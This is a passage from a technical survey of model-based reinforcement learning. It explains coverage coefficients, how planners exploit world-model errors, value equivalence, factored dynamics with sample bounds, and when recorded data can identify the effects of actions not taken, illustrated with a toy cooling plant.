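The ratio takes no account of generalisation. It treats a pair with no records as a pair where the model could predict anything. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, define a coefficient that also depends on the set $\mathcal{M}$ of models the learner considers possible:

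$$C^\dagger_\pi = \sup_{P' \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P', P)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P', P)^2\big]}$$

The total variation distance (TV) at a pair is half the L1 error there. The coefficient is large only if some model in the set can be badly wrong on the pairs the policy visits while being nearly right on the data. The coefficient never exceeds $C_\pi$.

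In the small plant, suppose the learner considers only deterministic tables that obey the earlier rule that neither more cooling nor a colder start leaves the vessel hotter. In truth, a normal vessel turns hot with the cooling off, and a hot vessel stays hot with half cooling. Any table that wrongly predicts that an uncooled hot vessel won't stay hot must also be wrong about both of these pairs, so an error on the missing pair means mispredicting at least 63 of the 2,000 records (60 for the first pair and 3 for the second). For the policy that leaves a hot vessel uncooled, the coefficient therefore falls from infinity to about 32.

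This requires the true transition function to be in the set. If a hot vessel bursts when uncooled, the true function is outside the set and the figure of 32 is useless. Assumptions about factored dynamics can similarly support an accuracy claim about the full product, as the next section explains.

A developer who has no such assumption can only test the model on other pairs. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) observe in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a wrong model can look like the true one until someone finds the distribution of situations that exposes its errors. Their method runs the policy that one candidate model recommends and checks another candidate's predictions in the states that policy reaches. In the small plant, one run of the coolant-saving policy from a hot start would expose the shortcut.

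### Why planners find the errors

The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose the model badly overrates 0.1% of plans and is right about the rest. Among 10,000 plans, about ten will be overrated, and the planner will pick one of them if their inflated scores beat all the accurate ones. If errors are independent, the chance that the candidates include at least one overrated plan is 2% for 20 plans, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000.

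*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect in published world models, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. One of the planners tested, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples new ones around those. After 30 rounds it has scored 9,000 sequences. Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan after every round.

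On a task where an agent must pass through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less.

The failures on the wall task were traced to a mistake in the data. For the same action, the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model learned both distances, and its validation loss was normal. It therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, which led the planner to choose actions that were too large. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82%.

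Limiting actions to the range of the training data helped only partly on the wall task. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it did not change the share of solved problems that the planner lost. Only 3% of the planned actions there were out of range, so the problem was how in-range actions were combined. Failed plans were hard to spot from the predictions, because nearly all of them ended, according to the model, in a state that looked as realistic as a real image.

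In Tian and colleagues' remedy, a small network uses two consecutive predicted states to estimate the total movement commanded between them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that total. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. Penalising disagreement between several models, an approach covered later, reached 61%. Replanning after carrying out part of a plan also helps. With replanning and shorter searches, the unmodified planner succeeded 88% of the time.

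Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, gave a planner 4, 8 or 12 updates at one decision and got 9, 8 and 7 successes out of 16. The extra updates lowered the predicted cost of plans that then failed, but both of the lost successes were in the same scene. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns for several planners. The predicted returns were too high for all of them, by nearly the same amount. A planner that followed the model's gradients showed no sign of exploiting the model more than one that sampled plans at random. Much of the overestimate came from value estimates deliberately fitted high, which raise the scores of all plans.

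### Being right only about what matters

One reply to these demands is that an agent doesn't need accurate predictions of everything. In the proof of the simulation lemma, the model's error matters only through the sum $\sum (P - \hat P)V$. This sum is small when the L1 error is small, but also when the model's only error is to swap next states of equal value. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) notes that, conversely, a model trained to predict well may not rank actions correctly. The AnyGoal results discussed later also show a gap between prediction error and planning success.

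*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm and colleagues, 2020) turns this reply into a definition. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ that assign a number to each state. A model with rewards $\hat r$ and transitions $\hat P$ is *value equivalent* to the environment if, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$, every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$ and every state $s$,

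$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, s' \sim \hat P}\big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, s' \sim P}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

A planner works out values step by step, updating them as it goes. If a learned model gives the same updates as a perfect model for all the policies and functions the planner uses, the planner reaches the same values with either model.

A model can have far fewer pairs to get right if it ignores details that don't affect what its users care about. Suppose the operators of the 12-gauge plant care only about pressure, which depends on three gauges whose next readings depend only on those three and the control setting. A model that ignores the other nine gauges has $1{,}000 \times 20 = 20{,}000$ pairs to get right instead of $2 \times 10^{13}$. Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle underlies several recent successes in reinforcement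 learning.

The drawback appears when the goal changes. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes such models as disregarding aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. If the operators later have to limit emissions, and one of the nine ignored gauges measures them, the pressure model can't help. In the small plant, if the only goal is to keep the vessel from being hot, cold and normal states are worth the same. A model that wrongly predicts a normal vessel will become cold, when it would stay normal, passes the test for that goal. If the product solidifies when cold, the same model will lead to bad decisions once solidification matters.

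Adding more goals to $\mathcal{V}$ protects against this, but the model then has to get more of the environment right. Suppose $\mathcal{V}$ contains the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each state, a function that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and $\Pi$ lets the agent take any action in any state. The zero function forces the model's rewards to match the true ones, and the other functions then force all its transition probabilities to match the true ones.

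A safety check is a hard case for value equivalence because the reward may omit harms that the check should catch. A model can also be value equivalent for the operators' usual policy but wrong about what happens when a hot vessel is left uncooled, because that policy always cools hot vessels.

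## Learning the parts: how factored dynamics avoid the full product

In many systems, each part responds to only a few others, so a model that must be right about every state-action pair may not need data on all of them. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of a long production line where only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it over a single time step. A learner can then study how each machine responds to its neighbours and combine the results to predict the whole line.

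### Parents, mechanisms and contexts

Suppose the state has $K$ parts, $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_K)$. The *parents* of a part are the parts of the current state and action that affect its next value. Its *mechanism* is the rule that gives the probability of each next value for each combination of the parents' values. Dynamics are factored if the transition function is the product of the mechanisms:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} P_i\big(s'_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i(s,a)\big)$$

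Here $\mathrm{pa}_i(s,a)$ lists the values of part $i$'s parents. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the random changes in each part are independent of those in the others. A random dip in voltage that disturbs two gauges would make the formula wrong, but treating the two gauges as one part with 100 possible readings would fix this.

Suppose that pipes connect the plant's 12 gauges in a ring. Each gauge's next reading depends on its own current reading, the readings of its two neighbours and the control setting. Each mechanism then has $10^3 \times 20 = 20{,}000$ possible inputs, or *contexts*. The 12 mechanisms together have 240,000 contexts, compared with $2 \times 10^{13}$ state-action pairs. Each recorded transition provides information about 12 contexts, one per gauge. The tables for all the mechanisms contain 2.4 million probabilities and take up about ten megabytes.

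If the plant is deterministic, 20,000 well-chosen trials are enough to learn all of it. The operator picks three readings and repeats them around the ring, so that gauges 1, 4, 7 and 10 show the first, gauges 2, 5, 8 and 11 the second, and gauges 3, 6, 9 and 12 the third. Any gauge and its two neighbours then show all three readings. Trying all 1,000 choices of three readings at each of the 20 settings therefore tests every mechanism in every context exactly once. At one trial a second, this takes less than six hours, while trying every pair would take 630,000 years. The operator can then use the product formula to predict the other 19,999,999,980,000 pairs correctly.

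Operators can rarely set gauges at will, and ordinary records cover contexts much less evenly. In the earlier example of 20 records, all 12 gauges showed the same reading as one another in each record. The records included every value but only 20 of each mechanism's 20,000 contexts. Only the 20 recorded state-action pairs have all their contexts in the data, so factoring covers no additional pairs.

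### A bound on the worst-case error

When results are partly random, each context needs many samples. Pitis and colleagues proved how many are enough for a model that simply counts how often each next value followed each context. Let $d$ be the number of values a part can take, $n$ the number of samples in each context and $c$ an unspecified constant. If

$$n \ge \frac{c\,K^2 d\,\log(|S||A|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

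then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the L1 error is at most $\epsilon$ at every one of the $|S||A|$ pairs, whether or not they occur in the data.

The proof starts with a single mechanism in a single context. With $n$ samples of a variable that has $d$ possible values, the estimated distribution has an L1 error of at most about $\sqrt{d \log(1/\delta)/n}$. The proof then extends this bound to the whole state by replacing the true mechanisms with the learned ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the predicted distribution by no more than that mechanism's own error, so the total error is at most the sum of the $K$ errors. An error of $\epsilon/K$ per mechanism therefore keeps the total within $\epsilon$, which is the source of the factor $K^2$.

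The last step extends the result to all pairs at once. The chance that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of each pair's chance of failing. Limiting each pair's chance to $\delta/(|S||A|)$ therefore keeps the sum at most $\delta$. The number of samples depends on the logarithm of that limit, so the stricter limit requires only modestly more samples.

A corollary converts samples per context into a total number of transitions $N$, assuming that the contexts come up equally often. The formula allows for $m$ regions of the state-action space with different parents, and the ring has one region:

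$$N \ge \frac{c\,m K^2 \big(|S|^2|A|/m^2\big)^{1/K} \log(|S||A|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad N \ge \frac{c\,|S|^2|A| \log(|S||A|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

for a model without factoring. The exponent $1/K$ is what makes the saving exponential.

For the plant, take $c = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ (a model that misplaces at most 5% of the probability) and $\delta = 0.05$. The theorem then requires about 4.8 million samples per context. Each gauge has 20,000 contexts and every transition provides a sample for all 12 gauges, so the total is about $10^{11}$ transitions, compared with about $7 \times 10^{28}$ for a model without factoring. Using $c = 1$ in the corollary gives too low a total for this plant, only $6 \times 10^7$, because its $c$ includes a factor for the overlap between parent sets. That factor is about 1,600 here, because each gauge is a parent of three mechanisms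 and the control setting is a parent of all 12.

The bound requires far fewer transitions than trying every state-action pair, since $10^{11}$ transitions can include at most one pair in 200. It is still impractical, because collecting the data at one transition a second would take about 3,000 years. Guaranteeing a value to within one point with the simulation lemma requires a tighter $\epsilon$ of about 0.0002, which multiplies the number of transitions by 250,000.

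Some of this total comes from how the proof counts possible failures, and counting them over the 240,000 contexts instead of all the pairs would roughly halve it. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) offers a more usable approach for systems whose factoring is known. After any number of transitions, its method gives a lower bound on how well a policy will perform in the real system, so an engineer can check whether the data collected so far are enough.

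### Experiments with recombined data

Pitis and colleagues also tested whether the structure helps neural networks, which their theorem doesn't cover. In most of a square arena, an agent's horizontal position depends only on its previous horizontal position and the horizontal part of its command, and likewise for the vertical. But in the top right quadrant, each part of the command affects both coordinates. Such dynamics are *locally factored*, meaning that each coordinate's parents differ between regions of the state-action space. The researchers trained three networks on 35,000 transitions from left-to-right and bottom-to-top journeys. One had no built-in structure, one modelled the coordinates separately everywhere, and one modelled them separately except in the top right quadrant. The table gives their mean squared errors, multiplied by 100.

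| Test pairs | No structure | Simple structure everywhere | Structure by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training distribution | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| New combinations of familiar parent values | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Random | 4.40 | 3.17 | 2.03 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would pick the network that generalises worst. The last row also shows a limit of factoring, because random pairs include parent values that the data hardly cover.

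In a harder test, a simulated robot used a long hook to sweep two boxes to one side of a table. The recordings only showed it sweeping one box aside and leaving the other in the middle. The method, MoCoDA, generated new state-action pairs by combining familiar parent values, used the factored model to predict their results, and trained a policy on those predictions. Policies trained with the TD3-BC algorithm on the recordings alone succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding the generated transitions raised the success rate to 39%, and rebalancing them to cover the possible box positions evenly raised it to 84%. With an unfactored model, the success rate on the rebalanced data was only 26%.

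These are averages over three training runs. A second algorithm showed a similar pattern at lower success rates, and two others failed with every dataset. The researchers gave the model its structure and used their knowledge of the target task when rebalancing. The experiment is good evidence that a correct structure helps, but it does not show how to find that structure.

### The advantage over learning without a model

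Sun and colleagues proved that factoring can give an exponential advantage. They constructed a family of deterministic environments that last $H$ steps and have $H$ state variables, each with a single parent. A learner that works with the set of possible models finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of trials polynomial in $H$. Any model-free learner needs on the order of $2^H$ trials, which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 steps. With far fewer trials, there is at least one environment in the family where it has at least a one-in-three chance of producing a policy whose reward is at least 0.5 below the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

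The result depends on Sun and colleagues' definition of "model-free", under which a learner has access to a state only through the scores that its candidate value functions or policies assign to it. These scores can be too coarse to determine the value of each variable. With a richer set of candidates, the scores can identify the state, which removes the gap. The model-based learner is also given each variable's parents and a set of models that includes the true one, which a learner in practice may not have.

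Their method of testing candidate models, described earlier, starts each round with the surviving model that predicts the highest reward. How long it takes depends on what they call the witness rank, roughly the number of different distributions of situations needed to detect every wrong model. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the measures that replace the number of states and actions in theoretical guarantees. For factored dynamics, the witness rank is small enough to give a polynomial bound, but the bound can still be huge because it includes the cube of the number of parameters. For the 12-gauge plant, that cube is more than $10^{19}$.

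Even when a factored model is small, finding the best policy can take exponentially long in the worst case, as Osband and Van Roy point out. Their algorithms learn in a time that grows polynomially with the number of parameters, but rely on a separate planner to find the policy.

### Dynamics that factor only approximately

Few real systems split cleanly. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, give the example of a battery at a wind farm. The state consists of the wind power, the electricity price and the battery's charge, and the action is how much to charge or discharge. Wind power has a weak effect on the next price, since plentiful wind can push prices down. Ignoring this effect gives a model with three separate mechanisms:

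$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = P(\text{wind}' \mid \text{wind})\; P(\text{price}' \mid \text{price})\; P(\text{charge}' \mid \text{charge}, a)$$

Lu and colleagues bound the error in the action values that a learner computes from such a model:

$$\|\hat Q - Q^*\|_\infty \le \epsilon + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_R$$

The term $\epsilon$ shrinks as the learner collects samples, and the number of samples needed depends on the sizes of the separate components rather than the size of the full product. $\Delta_P$ is the largest error in any transition probability that comes from cutting the weak links, and $\Delta_R$ is the corresponding error in the reward. More data cannot reduce either. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier on $\Delta_P$ is 9,900, so a $\Delta_P$ of 0.001 adds 9.9 to a bound on values that run from 0 to 100.

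A coarser split needs more data but ignores fewer links between parts of the state. In one experiment on a state with four weakly interacting parts, a four-component split worked best with few samples, a two-component split worked best with a moderate number, and the unsplit model was most accurate with many. On the battery problem, the three-component model led to penalty costs 19.3% lower than an unfactored model's with 60,000 samples, which a wind farm would take about a year to collect.

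However, a low average loss doesn't show that the missing links are harmless. $\Delta_P$ is a maximum over all pairs, so a link that matters in only one emergency still makes it large. An engineer with no data from that emergency can't measure the link's effect.

Lu and colleagues also prove nearly the same guarantee for a model-free method, a version of Q-learning that is given which parts of the state affect which. This version reads those parts directly, so it seems to fall outside Sun and colleagues' definition of model-free. It can also sample any state-action pair at will, whereas Sun and colleagues' learners have to explore. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the structure, whether or not the learner builds an explicit model.

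### Familiar inputs in unfamiliar combinations

A new pair can be predictable even if the learner has never seen anything like it as a whole. Nam and colleagues state a condition for this. Let $\mathcal{C}^{\text{te}}$ be the set of complete combinations of state and action in the test, and let $\mathcal{U}_k^{\text{tr}}$ and $\mathcal{U}_k^{\text{te}}$ be the contexts of mechanism $k$ that occur in training and in the test. The favourable case is

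$$\mathcal{C}^{\text{te}} \not\subseteq \mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}} \quad \text{while} \quad \mathcal{U}_k^{\text{te}} \subseteq \mathcal{U}_k^{\text{tr}} \;\text{ for every } k$$

A state-action combination can be new even when every mechanism receives only inputs it was trained on. In that case, if mechanism $k$ has an error of at most $\epsilon_k$ on its training inputs, the error for the whole next state is at most $\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}$. With 12 mechanisms that are each accurate to within 0.1, the total error is at most 0.35.

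The mechanisms may differ between *regimes* such as free motion, contact and grasping, and the condition must then hold within each regime. The result also assumes that the right mechanisms can be identified from the training data, that the model can identify which regime applies, and that the environment works the same way at test time. Nam and colleagues present the result as an illustration of when generalisation is possible, and don't argue that current models satisfy its conditions.

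Free motion meets the condition easily. In the Push-T recordings, an agent far from the block hardly ever moves further away from it. But as long as the agent touches nothing, its next position depends only on its current position and its movement. If the block starts in many different places, the agent leaves any given position in many directions across the recordings, each time towards the block. Moving away is new only in relation to the block, which isn't a parent of the agent's position.

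Contact is harder because the agent and the block are then parents of the same mechanism. How the block moves depends on where the agent touches it, which way the agent pushes and the block's orientation. An agent that has only pushed the block from the left has no experience of pushing it from the right, even if it has often stood on the right and often moved left. The new combination is among the inputs to a single mechanism, so knowing which variables are its parents does not help. Nam and colleagues' experiments, covered later, show a similar difference between free motion and contact.

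Choosing better input variables can reduce the number of contact situations the training data must cover. The block's movement depends on seven numbers, with two each for the agent's position, the agent's movement and the block's position, and one for the block's angle. Dividing each into ten bins gives $10^7$ contexts. On a uniform table away from the walls, only the agent's position and movement relative to the block matter. In coordinates fixed to the block, these are four numbers, which give $10^4$ contexts. A push in a new part of the table then falls in a context the training data already cover, unless it comes from an untried side of the block.

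This limitation matters for safety in the small plant. The temperature mechanism there has two parents, the current temperature and the cooling setting, so a hot vessel with the cooling off is a missing context, and factoring doesn't help to predict it. In the 12-gauge plant, a similar gap would affect many more pairs. If one gauge has never shown its top reading while the cooling was off, its mechanism lacks data for 100 contexts, one for each combination of its neighbours' readings. Those contexts occur in $10^{11}$ pairs, and no data supports the model's prediction for that gauge in any of them.

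### When the parts interact

Objects that move independently most of the time still collide, so factoring has to depend on the situation. Pitis and colleagues argue that a fixed structure rarely holds in all situations and that local factoring is much more realistic. However, the number of regions, each with its own factoring, is likely to grow exponentially with the number of parts. Twelve objects form 66 pairs, and if any set of pairs can be in contact, there are $2^{66}$, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$, patterns of contact. Their theorem treats each region separately, so the model learns nothing about other patterns from a collision observed in one. It can still need exponentially fewer samples than an unfactored model, but far too many to collect in practice.

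This objection to the theorem is strong, but it is weaker against a model that reuses its rules. The way two balls collide doesn't depend on whether two others are colliding across the table. A model with one rule for free motion and one for a collision between two balls can therefore predict patterns of collisions it has never seen. The model must also identify which rule applies, and it needs further rules for cases that can't be split into pairs, such as a ball trapped between two others.

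The length of a time step also determines how many parents a part has. In the ring of gauges, an influence travels one gauge further in each direction at every step. After two steps, a reading depends on five gauges, and after six steps it depends on all 12, as well as on the control settings in between. If the plant's computer stores only every sixth reading, the stored data lose the sparse structure that the plant has. An engineer can avoid this by recording more often, but a model with shorter steps has to chain more predictions to predict equally far ahead.

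### Learning the structure

The theorems of Sun and colleagues and of Osband and Van Roy assume the parents are known. If an engineer knows the parts but not the parents, searching for the parents need not take long. Each gauge has 220 possible sets of three parent gauges, so the plant has only 2,640 candidate mechanisms. The next section covers whether the records contain enough information to distinguish them. Finding the parts can be harder than finding the parents, especially when the input is an image.

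Some models learn the parts and their parents together. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers hidden state variables and a graph of their parents, and adds variables when new tasks require them. It predicts the reward using only the reward's parents in the graph.

Object-based models represent the world as items with properties. GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2024), in *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, describe a state as a list of items and their attributes, such as a potion that is in the inventory. An action is an attempt to give one item a new attribute. The model predicts only whether the attempt will succeed and assumes everything else stays the same. In crafting games and the dungeon game MiniHack, the model transferred to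 new types of items and new environments, sometimes without further training. In the main experiments, however, the agent was given the list of objects and the skills for changing them. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a network to extract the objects from images, but it needed labelled examples.

There is less evidence about how well such models handle new sets of objects. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features, such as a familiar cube in a new position, from new combinations of objects, and describes the performance of object-based world models on the latter as relatively understudied. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) reports a related result for policies, in which a robot policy that represents each object separately succeeded on 97% of trials with one cube but only 26% with six.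 A one-step model might do better because, unlike a policy, it doesn't have to handle the long-run consequences of having more objects.

Rules written as programs can represent local structure without a list of regions. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write many small programs that each predict some aspect of what happens next. The world model multiplies their predictions, weighting some programs more than others. It learned from a few observations and supported planning in unseen levels of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

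In OneLife, the system of Khan and colleagues, laws have preconditions, such as a zombie being present. The laws whose preconditions hold determine the parents for a transition, so nobody has to enumerate the possible situations. The transition changes only those laws' weights. Both OneLife and PoE-World need software that lists the objects in the game.

A correct program can also generalise further than a network. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), programs that passed a check stayed exact over 20-step rollouts and on inputs far outside the usual range, while a small trained network accumulated errors and broke down. The approach requires a symbolic state and dynamics that can be written as code. It is not used for images, which are handled by learned models.

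Like any learned model, a program that fits every recorded transition can still be wrong in conditions missing from the data, for example if the coolant boils at a temperature the vessel never reached during recording.

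## What the recorded data can reveal about actions not taken

A model can predict every recorded transition perfectly and still be completely wrong about what the action does. This can happen when the action in the data depends so closely on the state that their effects cannot be separated.

Let $z$ be how far a vessel's temperature is above its target and $a$ the amount of heating, with negative values for cooling. Suppose the true rule is

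$$z' = 0.9z + 0.5a$$

and an expert always chooses $a = -0.8z$. Substituting the expert's choice gives $z' = 0.9z - 0.4z = 0.5z$, so the deviation halves at every step. The rule $z' = 0.5z$, which ignores the action, therefore fits the records perfectly. So does $z' = 1.3z + a$, which makes heating twice as strong as it really is. For a vessel at $z = 1$, the three rules predict:

| Rule | Expert's action, $a = -0.8$ | No action, $a = 0$ | Heating, $a = 1$ |
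|---|---|---|---|
| $z' = 0.9z + 0.5a$ (true) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| $z' = 0.5z$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $z' = 1.3z + a$ | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The rule $z' = (0.5 + 0.8b)z + ba$ fits the records for any number $b$, including negative ones, which would mean that heating cools the vessel. At $z = 1$ and $a = 1$ it predicts $0.5 + 1.8b$, which can be any number. More records from the same expert don't help, and neither does testing on held-out records, because all these rules fit such records equally well. A rule is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind already collected would determine it, and here only the halving of $z$ under the expert's actions is identifiable.

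Neural networks can fall into the same trap. Nam and colleagues point out that where the behaviour policy offers little choice of action, a network can fit the data by predicting the average result of the policy's usual behaviour,

$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

which doesn't depend on the action supplied, and they measured such a loss of sensitivity in Push-T.

Some robot systems predict a likely future from the demonstrations and then infer an action that goes with it, without predicting what a given action would do. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proved that with unlimited data and perfect training, a system that samples futures in this way chooses each action exactly as often as it occurs in the demonstrations for that situation. Good performance on the task is therefore no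 evidence that the system can predict the effects of other actions.

### Varying the action

Now suppose the expert's hand is unsteady, so that $a = -0.8z + e$, where $e$ is random, independent of $z$, and has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The true next value is $0.5z + 0.5e$, while the rule with coefficient $b$ predicts $0.5z + be$. Its mean squared error is

$$(b - 0.5)^2\,\sigma^2$$

which is zero only for the true rule. With unlimited data, any amount of variation is enough to separate the rules.

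With limited data, the amount of variation in the expert's actions matters a great deal. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the two wrong rules in the table each have an error of 0.0025 on the expert's records. On actions that vary around the same average with a variance of 1, their error is 0.25, a hundred times as large. If the vessel's temperature also fluctuates by about 0.1 per step for other reasons, estimating $b$ with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 400 records at $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 40,000 at $\sigma = 0.01$.

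The data's usefulness depends on how much the action varies *in a given state*. The steady expert's actions varied as widely as the temperature did, but were useless for this purpose. In factored dynamics, the requirement is weaker, because the action only has to vary for given values of a mechanism's parents, as it does in the Push-T recordings of free motion. But the learner has to be given or infer the fact that the block's position isn't a parent, or it could attribute the effect of the agent's movement to the block.

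Even with many records, we can predict the result of $a = 1$ from the unsteady expert's small variations only if the rule stays linear that far from the usual action.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, tested the value of added variation on two simulated robot tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. They took a published world model, TD-MPC2, and retrained only the part that predicts the next state, using 100,000 interactions each time. They then ran the simulator from the same state with two slightly different actions and compared the true difference in outcome with the predicted one. A model whose predictions don't depend on the action would predict no difference, an error of 100%.

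Expert data gave similar errors in the predicted states with or without noise added to the actions. But the noise made the predicted effect of changing an action about 16% more accurate for the cube and 48% more accurate for the peg. Data collected over a uniform grid of the workspace did worst on both measures, and Gaggar and colleagues say this is probably because the data were too sparse. So some variation around competent behaviour helped more than even coverage, at least with this amount of data.

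### When the state is hidden in images

In the vessel example the learner can read the temperature directly. A model trained on images has to work out the state as well as the dynamics, and its encoder could distort the state in some complicated way that still allows good predictions.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) settles part of this problem, for states without actions. LeJEPA is a method for training encoders. It pulls the representations of successive observations together, while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian so that the encoder can't simply map everything to the same point. Suppose that the true state consists of independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, which change according to

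$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. Klindt and colleagues proved that the best possible encoder then recovers the true state, apart from a rotation or reflection of its coordinates.

The proof splits the function the encoder computes into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. From one step to the next, the linear part has a correlation of $\rho$, the quadratic part $\rho^2$ and the cubic part $\rho^3$, or 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when $\rho = 0.9$. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive representations less alike, which training penalises. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

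In their test on images of a simulated two-joint arm, the results depended heavily on how the data were collected. When the joint angles were sampled from a Gaussian, the learned representation matched the true angles with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match. When the data came from recordings of a trained policy pursuing goals, the overall $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5. Those recordings violated several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the lower score can't be attributed to any one of them.

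### Recovering the effect of the action

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extended the analysis to actions. They assume that the hidden state follows

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise independent of the state and action. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the distribution of states, with variance 1 in every direction, stays the same over time. The learner sees $x_t = g(z_t)$, where $g$ is an unknown function that loses no information. It trains an encoder $h$, whose output must be Gaussian, and a continuous predictor $F$ that maps the representation and the action to the next representation.

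Two margins determine whether this works. Let $R$ be the covariance of $Az_t + Ba_t$, the predictable part of the next state, and write $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ for a matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues, which here are the variances in the least and most variable directions. The margins are

$$\gamma_{\text{rep}} = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2 \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{tr}} = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(a_t \mid z_t)]\big)$$

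The representation margin $\gamma_{\text{rep}}$ corresponds to the comparison between $\rho$ and $\rho^2$. It is positive if the least predictable direction of the state is more predictable than any nonlinear feature. If the eigenvalues of $R$ are 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is $0.5 - 0.36 = 0.14$. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is negative and the theorem doesn't apply.

The transition margin $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is the variance of the actions in a given state along the direction in which they vary least. That direction can be a combination of controls. If operators always turn two valves by the same amount, the difference between their settings never changes, so the margin is zero even though each setting varies. The data then can't show how much each valve contributes.

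The theorem states that if both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor with the lowest possible expected error satisfy

$$h(g(z)) = Qz \qquad\qquad F(y,a) = QAQ^\top y + QBa$$

for some rotation or reflection $Q$. The encoder recovers the state, and the predictor gives the correct average next state for *every* state and action.

The theorem relies on unlimited data. Gaussian variation eventually reaches every action in every state, however small the variance, so the support includes the whole state-action space. But with $\sigma = 0.2$, the heating action at $z = 1$ lies nine standard deviations from the expert's usual choice, which happens less than once in a billion billion records. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which complete support is enough to determine the model, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will extrapolate correctly beyond the pairs in a finite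 dataset.

A further theorem measures how fragile the recovery is when the margin is small. For any $\delta > 0$, there is a predictor whose excess error is $\delta$ on the behaviour policy's actions and

$$\frac{\delta}{\rho_{\text{tr}}}$$

on actions with the same average in each state but a variance of 1 in every direction. The proof takes the correct predictor and adds an error along the least varied action direction, where the training data hardly penalise it. If the policy adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its actions, $\rho_{\text{tr}} = \sigma^2$, so at $\sigma = 0.2$ the error can be 25 times as large. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it.

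Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that training does find predictors of this kind. They used two-dimensional states and actions, four nonlinear functions to disguise the state, 100,000 transitions per run and five runs for each setting. They varied the representation margin from −0.26 to 0.24 while choosing actions independently of the state. Errors fell smoothly as the margin grew, with no jump at zero, so a positive margin is sufficient, but zero is apparently not a sharp boundary in practice.

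To test the transition margin, they raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 without changing the overall spread of the actions. They evaluated all models on the same test actions, drawn with a standard deviation of 2. At $\sigma = 0$, predictions were accurate for the policy's own actions and badly wrong for the test actions, even though the encoder had recovered the state well. The estimated effects of the state and the action both improved as $\sigma$ increased.

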